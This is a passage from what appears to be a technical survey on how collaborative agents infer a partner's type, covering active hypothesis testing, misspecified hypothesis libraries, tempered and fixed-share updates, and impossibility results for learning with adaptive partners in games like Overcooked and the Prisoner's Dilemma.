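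Statisticians study this problem as *active hypothesis testing*. In *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) consider a decision maker who chooses among several tests and is penalized for each observation and for announcing the wrong hypothesis. They prove a lower limit on the total penalty. Apart from a constant, the expected number of observations is at least the log odds still needed divided by the highest KL divergence of any test. If all the available tests are uninformative, the decision maker will therefore need many observations, however well they choose among the tests.

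Chernoff's 1959 rule for choosing tests is to take the most probable hypothesis at each step and run the test, or random mixture of tests, that best separates it from its closest rival. If the onion specialist is most probable, the agent should keep fetching onions. If the gap filler is most probable, the agent should use a mixture. Fetching onions separates the gap filler from the onion specialist but not from the dish specialist, because the gap filler and the dish specialist both respond by fetching onions in 10% of rounds. Carrying dishes separates the gap filler from the dish specialist but not from the onion specialist. The best mixture is fetching onions in 60% of rounds and carrying dishes in 40%. This gains 0.70 nats per round against either rival, so the agent needs about seven rounds.

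As the penalty for a mistake grows, the ratio of the loss under Chernoff's rule to the lowest possible loss approaches one. Early on, though, the leading hypothesis may be wrong, and the tests that suit it may be useless for finding the right one. Chernoff's proof avoids this problem by assuming that every test separates every pair of hypotheses, but fetching onions does not separate every pair. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) drops the assumption by having the rule occasionally choose a test at random. Naghshvar and Javidi instead begin with a mixture of tests that separates all pairs, and switch to Chernoff's rule once the probability of one hypothesis passes a threshold above one half.

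Chernoff's rule also assumes that every test carries the same penalty. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) describes how the rule performs in a system that incurs a penalty for each process it monitors. The rule always monitors every process, so it finishes quickly but incurs a high penalty. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013) allows for tests with different penalties, and for observations that depend on earlier ones, as a partner's actions do. For a collaborator, the penalty for a test is usually the reward the collaborator gives up by not doing the most useful job.

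HBA's look-ahead accounts for that cost automatically, but is rarely feasible to compute exactly. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, reward the agent directly for reducing its uncertainty. Their robot maximises

$$\mathcal{H}(b_t) - \mathcal{H}(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

where b is the posterior over the person's internal state, 𝓗 is its entropy, r_goal is the ordinary reward for the task, and λ sets the balance between them. On average, the drop in entropy is the expected information gain.

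In the second round of the kitchen example, fetching onions has an expected information gain of 0.27 nats and an expected payoff of 0.77, while carrying dishes has a gain of 0.08 nats and a payoff of 0.81. Onions therefore score higher under this objective whenever λ is below about 4.2. This is true even if the second round is the last and the information can't improve any later decision, in which case HBA would carry dishes. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment and don't claim that their method solves the full planning problem.

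In one study, a self-driving car had to find out whether another driver was paying attention. The car modelled the driver as maximising a reward, which the researchers learned from driving data. For a distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions. The car simulated how each kind of driver would respond to its possible manoeuvres and chose one for which the responses differed. It learned to edge into the driver's lane, brake in front of the driver and inch into a junction, although nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. A passive version of the car only avoided collisions and updated its beliefs from whatever it happened to observe.

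Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator, sometimes concentrating on the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car estimated both attentive and distracted drivers' states more accurately than the passive car did. At the junction, attentive drivers slowed down when the probing car inched forward, but attentive and distracted drivers behaved similarly with the passive car. The reported differences are highly significant (p < .0001), but with so few drivers, this probably reflects many measurements of the same people. The study measured the accuracy of the estimates, not how well or safely the two cars shared the road.

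The ordinary reward limited the probing. When the driver seemed distracted, the car moved back into its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the junction. Sadigh and colleagues still list safe exploration as an open problem. They had not tested whether people would accept a car that probes them, and they assumed that a driver's style stays the same. They suggest that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive, which would change the style the car was trying to measure.

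Later work on driving has extended the method without settling these questions. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the car used what it had learned to improve the driver's experience and the overall result compared with passive learning, but the drivers were simulated and again their style didn't change. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) also chooses lane-change manoeuvres for their information gain, and argues that Chernoff's rule captures only part of that gain because it measures only how far apart pairs of hypotheses are. It treats the manoeuvre as two-way communication, since the other driver is also drawing conclusions about the car.

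## When no hypothesis matches the partner

Probing helps an agent choose among its hypotheses, but a real person's policy is rarely one of them. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) shows that when no hypothesis is true, the posterior still becomes confined to a set of hypotheses under certain conditions. That set may contain more than one hypothesis, and the posterior may keep shifting among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) shows that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution.

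The formula for expected log odds shows why. If π₁ and π₂ are both wrong, the expected gain of π₁ over π₂ after t actions is

$$\sum_s N_t(s)\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_1(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where N_t(s) is again the expected number of times the partner acts in state s. The less wrong hypothesis keeps gaining for as long as the game lasts. Because the agent's own actions affect which states come up, they can also affect which wrong hypothesis wins.

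### Certainty about a wrong policy

Suppose a partner goes right around a counter on 70% of trips. The agent has two hypotheses, that the rate is 90% or that it is 40%, and initially considers them equally probable. Their KL divergences from the true distribution are 0.154 and 0.184 nats, so the 90% hypothesis gains an average of 0.03 nats per trip over the other and reaches odds of 99 to 1 after about 150 trips.

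The agent's prediction gets worse during the interaction. At the start, it averages the two hypotheses and gives "right" a probability of 65%, which is close to the truth, but by the end it gives 90%. Weights of 60% and 40% would produce the true probability, but Bayes' rule assumes that only one hypothesis can be true, so it doesn't preserve a useful mixture.

The agent may also become sure of the worse hypothesis. Each trip to the right adds 0.81 to the log odds and each trip to the left subtracts 1.79, so random variation easily outweighs the average gain of 0.03 per choice. After 150 choices, the 40% hypothesis is still ahead in about four games in ten, and in about one game in four its odds have passed 99 to 1. Its chance of being ahead falls below 1% only after about 8,500 choices.

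Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found this pattern while investigating why Bayesian methods give suspiciously high probabilities to evolutionary trees. In one example, a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times and the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%. They are equally wrong, yet one of them gets a posterior above 99% in about 73% of cases. If the hypotheses are 42% and 60%, the worse one still passes 99% in 14.8% of cases. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method can become overconfident before it becomes reliable. This problem arises when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. With 40% and 42%, which are both too low, the method reliably favours the better one. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

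### When a wrong hypothesis does no harm

Whether the error matters depends on what the agent does with its prediction. Suppose the partner goes right 70% of the time, but the agent believes the hypothesis that it does so 90% of the time. The agent can take the left side of the counter or wait. Waiting earns nothing, a free passage earns 1, and a collision loses 1. Going left is then worthwhile if the partner goes right more than half the time, so the agent acts as it would if it knew the true rate. If a collision loses 4 instead, going left is worthwhile only above 80%. The agent still goes left, expecting to gain 0.5 per trip, but loses 0.5 on average. More observations won't correct the error, because none of the agent's other hypotheses predicts the partner better.

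Albrecht and colleagues analyse this question for tasks that an agent either finishes or doesn't. In their example, the agent must choose the same action as a partner who alternates left, right, left, right. The agent's library contains one type that always goes right and another that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" in the second round, so the agent finishes by then.

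If the library instead contains only one type, which alternates right, left, right, left, the agent always chooses the opposite of what its partner does, even though it expects to match each time. Even if the type allowed for occasional slips, its posterior would stay at 1 because the library contains no other type.

Albrecht and colleagues call such a set of types *critical*. The agent can then get stuck forever in a group of states where the task is unfinished, even though at every point some action could finish it, both in reality and by the agent's own estimate.

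One way to find out when wrong types are good enough is to compare the agent with an ideal one that always knows its partner's type. If the types aren't critical and every action the agent chooses could really lead to completing the task, the agent has some chance of finishing whenever the ideal agent does. If it also enters only states that the ideal agent might enter, it is certain to finish whenever the ideal agent is. And if it chooses only actions that the ideal agent might choose, the two have the same probability of finishing, as long as neither discounts later rewards.

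None of these guarantees limits how long the task takes. Albrecht and colleagues address this with *probabilistic bisimulation*, which sorts states into classes and keeps finished states separate from unfinished ones. The two processes are bisimilar if, from any class, they move to every other class with the same probability. The chance of finishing within t steps is a sum over paths between classes, so it must be the same for both processes. The types can therefore be quite wrong about the partner, as long as the resulting play moves between classes with the same probabilities.

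Existing model-checking software can test for bisimulation, but it needs the partner's true type. A designer could therefore check a library against simulated partners before the task, but not against a partner whose type is unknown. The result also concerns finishing the task, not how much reward the agent earns along the way.

### Detecting a bad fit during the task

A posterior ranks hypotheses against one another and can't reveal that they are all poor. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test, which works as follows:

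1. At each step, the agent samples an action from the hypothesis, given the real history. This builds up an imitation record alongside the partner's real one.
2. It scores how well each record fits the hypothesis and takes the difference. One score compares the probability of each action with that of the most probable action at that step. Another compares how often each action occurred with how often the hypothesis predicted it.
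3. It generates more imitation records, typically 50, to learn how much this difference varies when the hypothesis is true, and fits a skewed bell curve to the results.
4. It divides the height of the curve at the real difference by the height at its peak, and rejects the hypothesis if the ratio is below 0.01. For an ordinary bell curve, a true hypothesis would fail this check about once in 400 times.

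The hypothesis can be a single type or the whole posterior-weighted mixture. In the counter example, even a simple count would reveal the problem early. After 30 trips, the partner will typically have gone right 21 times. Someone who goes right 90% of the time would do so 21 times or fewer in only about two games in a thousand.

Albrecht and colleagues first tried the test on partners that chose actions with random probabilities, regardless of what the other player did. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, and the hypothesis was false in half of the interactions. The test was often right at nearly 100% of steps. It failed when it used only the frequency score, because all the random partners had similar action frequencies in the long run. The computation took less than 10 milliseconds per step, even with 20 possible actions.

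With partners who adapted to the agent, the test generally accepted true hypotheses but had mixed success in rejecting false ones. A false hypothesis may differ from the partner's true policy only in situations that the agent's actions never bring about. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019), which presents the same test, calls it passive for this reason. Accuracy improved considerably when the agent acted at random and so saw more of its partner's behaviour, but acting at random is usually impractical for a collaborator.

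An agent that rejects a hypothesis may not have a better one. Albrecht and colleagues suggest switching to other types or to a default plan, such as the one with the best worst-case payoff. The agent should be slow to switch if its old reply still works. For example, when a collision loses 1, the test would reject the 90% hypothesis just as firmly, even though the agent is already playing correctly.

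A Bayesian alternative is to include a hypothesis that fits every partner moderately badly, such as a low value of the Boltzmann coefficient β. When Fisac and colleagues replayed 16 people's walks around the unmodelled coffee spill, a simulated quadcopter that inferred β kept further from the walkers and reached its goal sooner than one with a fixed high or low β.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to a robot arm carrying coffee. The robot's hypotheses included the possibility that people cared about the cup's distance from a laptop, but not about its distance from their own body. When 12 people showed the robot how to avoid the laptop, it usually inferred their aim with high confidence. When they guided the cup away from themselves, it correctly had low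 confidence in every hypothesis.

From a different starting position, however, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot then became highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence again, because other people had taken paths that ignored the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to be more common with a richer set of hypotheses, since one of them will often fit a single demonstration by accident.

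### Changing the library, the update or the prior

Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a type that learns in the library. If it is guaranteed to learn the partner's true behaviour, the other types eventually stop being critical, because the posterior shifts to the learner as its predictions improve. For the partner at the counter, the learner could estimate the chance of "right", starting with every value equally probable. After about 40 typical choices, the posterior would favour the learner over the 90% hypothesis by 99 to 1.

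The conditions for the guarantee are hard to meet, though. A learner that only counts actions would never discover that a partner alternates between left and right. One that keeps separate counts for every situation could, but would learn slowly in a kitchen with thousands of situations. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes a compromise in which agents first assign each teammate a model they have already learned, then revise it as they watch. The "human" teammate in its experiments was a program with preferences that the agents didn't know at first.

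Another remedy leaves the library alone and makes each observation count for less. The *tempered* posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, much as TALENTS does:

$$P_\eta(\pi \mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t,a_t) \;\propto\; P(\pi)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k \mid s_k)^{\eta}$$

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, argue for tempering with a regression example. Their models assume the same noise level at every data point, but about half of the points have no noise. One simple model is closest to the truth in KL divergence, yet the ordinary posterior shifts to more and more complicated models as data accumulate, and it predicts poorly. The theorems showing that the posterior concentrates on the closest hypothesis therefore depend on conditions that can fail even in a simple problem.

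Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data by checking how well the posterior from earlier observations predicts each new one. In one illustration, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, it did hardly worse than ordinary Bayes.

Tempering helps less when the agent has only a short list of partner types. With equal priors, multiplying the log odds by 0.4 can't change which hypothesis is ahead. After 150 trips around the counter, the agent is 99% sure of one of its two wrong hypotheses in just under half of games, compared with nearly three-quarters under Bayes' rule. The 40% hypothesis still leads in four games out of ten. The softened updates in PLASTIC and TALENTS also delay false certainty, which is useful mainly if the agent has some other way to find a better hypothesis.

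A broad prior such as the BPD avoids excluding the partner from the start. The table compares the remedies for a partner who has gone right on exactly 70% of trips so far. The last row uses the BPD with α = 0.2 and assumes both directions are equally rewarding.

| Hypotheses | Predicted chance of "right" after 10 trips | After 150 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 40% | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
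| The same, tempered with η = 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus a coin flip | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a learner | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| BPD | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The coin-flip hypothesis wins because it is closer to the truth than either of the original types. An agent that believes this hypothesis will correctly wait if a collision loses 4. If a collision loses 1, the agent sees no advantage in going left and may give up an average of 0.4 per trip.

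The BPD does well here because there is only one habit to learn. In a kitchen it needs more evidence than a short list would, as the previous section explains. It can also come close to excluding people who rarely deliver a soup. One early soup favours a rival policy by a factor of e⁷³. At 0.37 nats per action, the rate at which a 90% habit can be distinguished from a coin flip, an agent would need about 200 actions to overcome that factor. The BPD also covers only policies that depend on the current state, so it can't represent the partner who alternates between left and right unless the state records the last move.

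### The right type with the wrong reply

An agent can also identify its partner's type correctly and still respond badly. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, trace this to the way agents prepare their best responses. A type groups together individuals who behave alike, and the agent practises with some of them more than others. If it tends to try one reply on easy partners and another on difficult ones, the first reply will look better than it is. Xing and colleagues call this *type confounding*. It is a form of Simpson's paradox, which they illustrate with recovery rates from a medical study of kidney stones:

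| Patients | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% of 87 | 87% of 270 |
| Large stones | 73% of 263 | 69% of 80 |
| All | 78% of 350 | 83% of 350 |

Open surgery did better for both small and large stones but worse overall, because surgeons used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. An agent that treated "kidney stone patient" as one type would learn the wrong response, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

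Xing and colleagues' correction, CTCAT, weights each practice result by

$$w = \frac{p(\pi \mid \theta)}{p(\pi \mid \theta, n)}$$

This is how often the agent uses reply π with type θ in general, divided by how often it uses π with the individual n. Surgeons used open surgery on half of all patients but on only 24% of those with small stones, so each open surgery on a patient with small stones counts about twice. The overall recovery rates then become 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed.

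The researchers also tested CTCAT in a game where two predators chase prey. One of four replies was best for every partner of the same type, but the researchers arranged the training so that another looked better. Four existing methods, including MeLIBA, changed their choice depending on which partners they had trained with, while CTCAT kept choosing the best reply. Observing the partner for 15 steps instead of 5 helped most of the other methods only a little. CTCAT needs each partner's identity during training, and it assumes that nothing else distorts the results.

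### Partners unlike those in training

Researchers have recently tested agents with partners from outside their training population. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that adapt from the history of play, as the BPD's does, but choose the agent's own actions. The training data came from OvercookedV2 games with 80 partners produced by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed hand-written rules, and each stayed the same for 100 episodes.

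Two such methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points per episode on familiar layouts, where random play averaged 7.4. They averaged 2.6 and 6.9 on new layouts, where random play averaged 8.0. Scores hardly rose over the 100 episodes. Longer histories, information about the partner's actions and larger models made little consistent difference.

Jing and colleagues attribute this to a failure to infer the partner's policy. The flat scores support this explanation, since an agent that was learning about its partner should have improved. But the average scores are weak evidence about inference. With the most self-sufficient partners, even random play earned 35 to 40 points on four of the six familiar layouts, because the partner did the work. With the least capable partners, the trained agents scored nothing on those four layouts, perhaps because they couldn't make soup without the kind of help they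 were used to. The agents also failed with unseen partners trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that the strangeness of the hand-written partners wasn't the only cause.

*Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot physically assists a person, offers clearer evidence that the choice of training partners matters. The robot trained with only five simulated people and was tested with 625 others, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the first five. The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners shrank significantly when the robot trained with more partners, or when both groups were drawn at random from the same population.

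## When the partner changes or adapts

Inference can go wrong when a partner switches types, even if the library contains every type the partner might follow. The product posterior multiplies likelihoods over the whole history, so it assumes a single type produced every action.

Albrecht and colleagues give the simplest example of failure. One type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the partner's type is drawn at random before each move. Once the partner has played both actions, at least one observed action has probability zero under each type. The product of the action probabilities is then zero for both types, so the agent has no posterior.

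Types that allow for slips avoid this, but the longer the agent has known its partner, the longer it takes to notice a new habit. Suppose one type goes right around a counter on 90% of trips and the other goes left on 90%. Fifty trips to the right in a row multiply the odds in favour of the first type by 9⁵⁰. If the partner then starts going left, each trip divides the odds by 9, so the agent needs fifty trips just to return to its original odds. Occasional slips don't change this, because they slow the build-up and the reversal equally.

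### Adding likelihoods instead of multiplying them

One repair replaces the product with a sum:

$$P(\theta \mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t,a_t) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The *sum posterior* of Albrecht and colleagues estimates how much of the time the partner spends in each type. If the partner switches at random between "always A" and "always B", spending half its time in each, a type gains one point whenever the partner takes its action, and the posterior settles at 50% for each type.

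The sum posterior, which adds the likelihoods of the partner's actions instead of multiplying them, can fail when the partner never changes. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the agent gives equal prior probability to two types, one that always plays A and one that plays A half the time. Each action adds 1 to the first type's score and 0.5 to the second's, so the posterior stays at two thirds and one third. The product posterior would converge to probability 1 on the correct type.

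Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior finds the correct proportions if two averages fall to zero as play continues. The *average overlap* measures how far different types give probability to the same actions, and the *average stochasticity* measures how randomly the types act. In the example where the sum posterior fails, the average overlap is 0.75 and the average stochasticity is 0.5. They defend the conditions by arguing that learning agents explore less over time and that a library of similar types wastes computation. The first argument applies better to programs than to people with noisy habits. With the two 90% types at the counter, if the partner always follows the first type, the sum posterior stays at 82% for the first type and 18% for the second, however long the agent watches.

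When there are several partners, their types may be correlated. Suppose two partners each play "always A" or "always B", but never the same type at the same time. An agent that keeps a separate sum posterior for each partner gives all four combinations a probability of 25%, including the two that never occur. Albrecht and colleagues correct this by scoring combinations of types, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of partners.

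The sum posterior also counts old evidence as heavily as new. After fifty trips right and fifty left, it gives the two types equal weight, just as the product posterior does. The sum posterior suits a partner who keeps alternating between types better than one who permanently drops an old habit.

### Sharing weight between types

The *fixed-share* update keeps the multiplication but prevents any type's weight from becoming too small to recover. After each action a, the agent updates the weights w of its K types in two steps:

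$$\tilde{w}_k \;\propto\; w_k\,\pi_k(a \mid s)^{\eta}, \qquad w_k' = (1-\rho)\,\tilde{w}_k + \frac{\rho}{K}$$

The first step is the tempered update from the previous section. The second step takes a share ρ of the total weight and divides it equally among the types. When η is 1, the two steps together are exact Bayesian inference for a partner who, before each new action, picks a type at random from the library with probability ρ. With two types, half of these picks leave the type unchanged, so a 1% share corresponds to one change every 200 actions on average.

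The table shows the probability each method assigns to the left-going type in the earlier example, where the partner goes right fifty times and then starts going left.

| Trips left since the change | Product posterior | Sum posterior | Fixed share, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
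| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Sharing reduces the fifty trips to three because the odds against the left-going type never exceed about 177 to 1, and dividing them by 9 three times brings them below 1 to 1.

If the partner is steady, the share makes the agent too ready to see a change. A partner who goes right on 90% of trips will sometimes go left twice in a row, which lowers the weight of the correct type from 0.99 to 0.66. A third trip left makes the agent switch to the wrong type. The total excess log loss also no longer has a fixed limit. By the argument that gave the limit of ln(1/w), the expected excess is at most 0.69 nats plus 0.005 nats for every trip after the first, or about 1.7 nats over 200 trips. That is small, but the share does more harm when the types are similar. If the rival type goes right on 70% of trips, even an endless run of trips to the right can't raise the weight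 of the 90% type above about 0.98.

TALENTS, the system that groups latent vectors into clusters, also uses fixed-share updating, but its settings discount old evidence much faster. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the paper that presents it, gives η as 0.2 and the share as 40%. At the counter, neither type's weight would ever exceed 64% with these settings, and two trips in the new direction would change which type leads. TALENTS acts only on the leading cluster, so ranking the clusters correctly matters more than estimating their probabilities accurately. But with so large a share, its choice depends mainly on the partner's last few actions.

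To test the sharing step, the researchers paired TALENTS with a simulated partner and replaced that partner halfway through a 2,400-step game. A version that used the same update without sharing failed to recognise the new partner and earned less than TALENTS in the second half. This would be expected, because an agent that forgets nothing may need about 1,200 steps with the new partner to outweigh 1,200 steps of evidence for the first, and the game ends by then.

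The test shows that sharing works when a partner switches abruptly between fixed policies, which is the kind of change it assumes. The test is weaker evidence that sharing works when a partner's habits drift. The paper also cites a mathematical guarantee for fixed share, and infers from it that TALENTS will do no worse with an unfamiliar partner than the best response to the most similar strategy from training. However, the guarantee limits errors in predicting the partner, and accurate predictions don't ensure a good response.

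### How steady people are

The right share depends on how often people change, and the experiments in earlier sections give only indirect evidence of that. Laidlaw and Dragan predicted Overcooked players better with a prior that assumed consistent behaviour, which suggests that many habits last for much of a three-minute recording. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's exhibition games, the leading type changed often, which suggests that people do too, unless the library of types fitted them poorly. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* states that people's strategies can shift rapidly during a game, but doesn't measure this. Its human study had no version of TALENTS without sharing, so it can't show whether people changed often enough for sharing to help.

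There is better evidence that people adapt to the agent, as they did in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked games and in Team Space Fortress.

Unlike random switches, these changes are caused by the agent's own behaviour, so adapting faster isn't always better. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and each expects the other to stay on the same side. Both step across and block each other again, and this can repeat indefinitely. If one is slower to react, the other gets past. Similarly, an agent that forgets quickly can leave its partner without a stable policy to adapt to.

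### Predicting and optimising at the same time

Bayesian inference can, in principle, handle a partner who learns. A learning rule can itself be a fixed type, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies if the agent's prior includes the partner's rule. Meeting that condition is difficult. If the partner is also a Bayesian, each one's policy depends on its prior over the other's policies, so each prior has to include a policy that was computed from the other prior.

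*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) considers sets of strategies that don't favour a particular outcome in advance. Such a set treats both players alike and includes simple variants of its members, such as the same strategy with left and right exchanged. It also includes a deterministic counterpart for every random strategy. The paper shows that in many repeated games, no prior lets both players learn to predict every strategy in the set while also having a best response within it.

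The doorway example, in which two people each want exactly one of them to step forward, shows why. Suppose the man's best response to his beliefs is some deterministic strategy. The woman has a matching strategy in which she always makes the same move as he does, so they both step forward or both wait. If he could learn to predict her, he would do the opposite, and his original strategy would no longer be a best response. He must therefore be certain that she won't play the matching strategy, even though any set of strategies that treats the two players alike must include it.

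A simpler version of the conflict arises when each player believes that the other acts with fixed probabilities. Each player estimates the other's probabilities and adjusts its own play in response, so neither acts with fixed probabilities. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2005) shows that the conflict arises in a large class of games.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the condition on prediction is too strict for many coordination games. The woman who always matches the man's move also harms herself, so he need not predict her if he can assume that she is trying to do well. Norman requires players to learn only the course of play that results when both respond optimally to their beliefs. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian learning can succeed in many coordination games that Nachbar's result covers. For example, two people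 who each expect fixed behaviour can settle into a fixed order of turns, such as one always going first, and their beliefs then fit what they see. The conflict remains in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The result for coordination games is encouraging for teamwork, but Norman shows only that suitable beliefs exist, not that a robot and a person will have them.

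### A class that contains its own best responses

A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives nonzero probability to the policies the other players actually use. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any prior over these policies is also in the class. If tit for tat is added, some best responses fall outside the class.

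For a large class, Leike and colleagues use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that a program can ask whether another program will output 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The other program may use the same oracle, and a program may also ask about itself. This could create a paradox if a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. In this case p is one half, and the oracle gives each answer half the time. The program therefore outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

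The class of policies that programs can compute with such an oracle includes every ordinary computable policy. It also includes best responses to beliefs about policies in this class, so Bayesian agents can reason about one another without an endless regress. The oracle isn't computable. An algorithm can approximate it ever more closely but can't compute how close it has come, so the result proves that consistent beliefs are possible without providing a method for a robot.

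A grain of truth is also not enough if the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing what game it is. Each has a prior that makes any departure from its current routine look disastrous, so neither changes. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds, even though the second could do better by changing.

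Leike and colleagues solve this with *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. This provides enough exploration for the agents to approach a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium can still be a poor result for a team. In the small Prisoner's Dilemma class, for example, two Bayesian players may end up defecting forever.

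The 2016 paper did not fully prove the result for ordinary Bayesian agents in a known repeated game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues prove it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They also explain that the class avoids Nachbar's conflict because it contains random policies with no deterministic counterpart in the class, which Nachbar's conditions rule out.

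*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent's choice can be evidence about what a partner who reasons similarly will do. If it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the two choices as independent would defect. With a human partner, the benefit depends on how similarly the agent and the human reason, and they are likely to reason much less similarly than two copies of one program.

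### Partners that defeat every learning rule

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether any learning method, Bayesian or not, can guarantee good teamwork with an adaptive partner. In their setup, Alice knows the payoffs but not the strategy of her partner, Bob. She aims to earn as much on average, over an endless game, as she would have by playing the best single action throughout.

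Alice cannot guarantee full cooperation from a Bob who never forgives. One version of him cooperates fully only if she has never played her second action, and another only if she has never played her first, so her opening move rules out full cooperation with one of them. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only partners who forgive, meaning that if Alice commits to an action, her long-run average payoff must be the same whatever she did before.

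Even a forgiving partner can take a long time to respond. Under *fictitious play*, a standard learning rule, Bob replies to the action Alice has played most often. If she has played one action 100 times, he won't follow her to a new one until she has played it more than 100 times. After a trial of 50 rounds, she would wrongly conclude that the new action earns nothing. The guarantees for earlier algorithms assume that a trial of limited or slowly growing length is enough.

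Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no algorithm succeeds with every forgiving partner. In their game, each player picks one of N actions, and Alice earns 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The proof builds a different Bob for each kind of learner:

- If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he matches only one particular action, one that she was unlikely to choose. With ten actions she averages at most about 0.2, although that action would have earned her 1.
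- If Alice never stops switching, Bob plays at random each time until she has almost certainly moved on. He would have matched any action she kept to for long enough, but she hardly ever finds out, and averages about 0.1.

An algorithm that mixes the two approaches still falls short of the best single action by at least about 0.32 with ten actions and by nearly 0.5 with very many.

This Bob has to know Alice's algorithm, and for some algorithms no computer program could carry out his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every forgiving partner with a computable strategy. Bob's behaviour also makes little sense for someone who wants the team to succeed, because he withholds cooperation until Alice gives up.

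Loftin and Oliehoek, like Norman, suggest assuming that the partner adapts for a reason. Bob might use the simplest strategy that is a best response to some belief about Alice, which would rule out needless punishments. Or he might reason only to a limited depth, as in the level-k models described earlier. Loftin and Oliehoek leave to future work the design of learning algorithms with guarantees for such partners.

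## Whether inference improves teamwork

Correctly inferring a partner's habit helps an agent only if the habit affects what the agent should do. Suppose the partner has one of two equally likely habits. In each round, matching the habit earns 10, mismatching it earns nothing, and a safe action earns 7 with either habit. An agent that doesn't know the habit should take the safe action, since guessing would earn only 5 on average. An agent that knows the habit can match it and earn 10, which is 3 more per round.

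If the agent gives the more likely habit a posterior probability of p, matching that habit has an expected payoff of 10p. The posterior therefore changes the agent's choice only when p is above 0.7. If the safe action earns 9.5, the threshold rises to 0.95, and knowing the habit for certain adds only 0.5 per round.

A higher threshold also takes more evidence to reach. Suppose the agent sees the partner take an action that has a probability of 0.8 under one habit and 0.2 under the other. The posterior for the first habit rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the safe action earns 7, that is enough to act on, and the expected gain in the next round is 1. If the safe action earns 9.5, the agent needs three such observations that all favor the same habit. Three observations agree only 52% of the time, so the expected gain in the next round is just 0.18.

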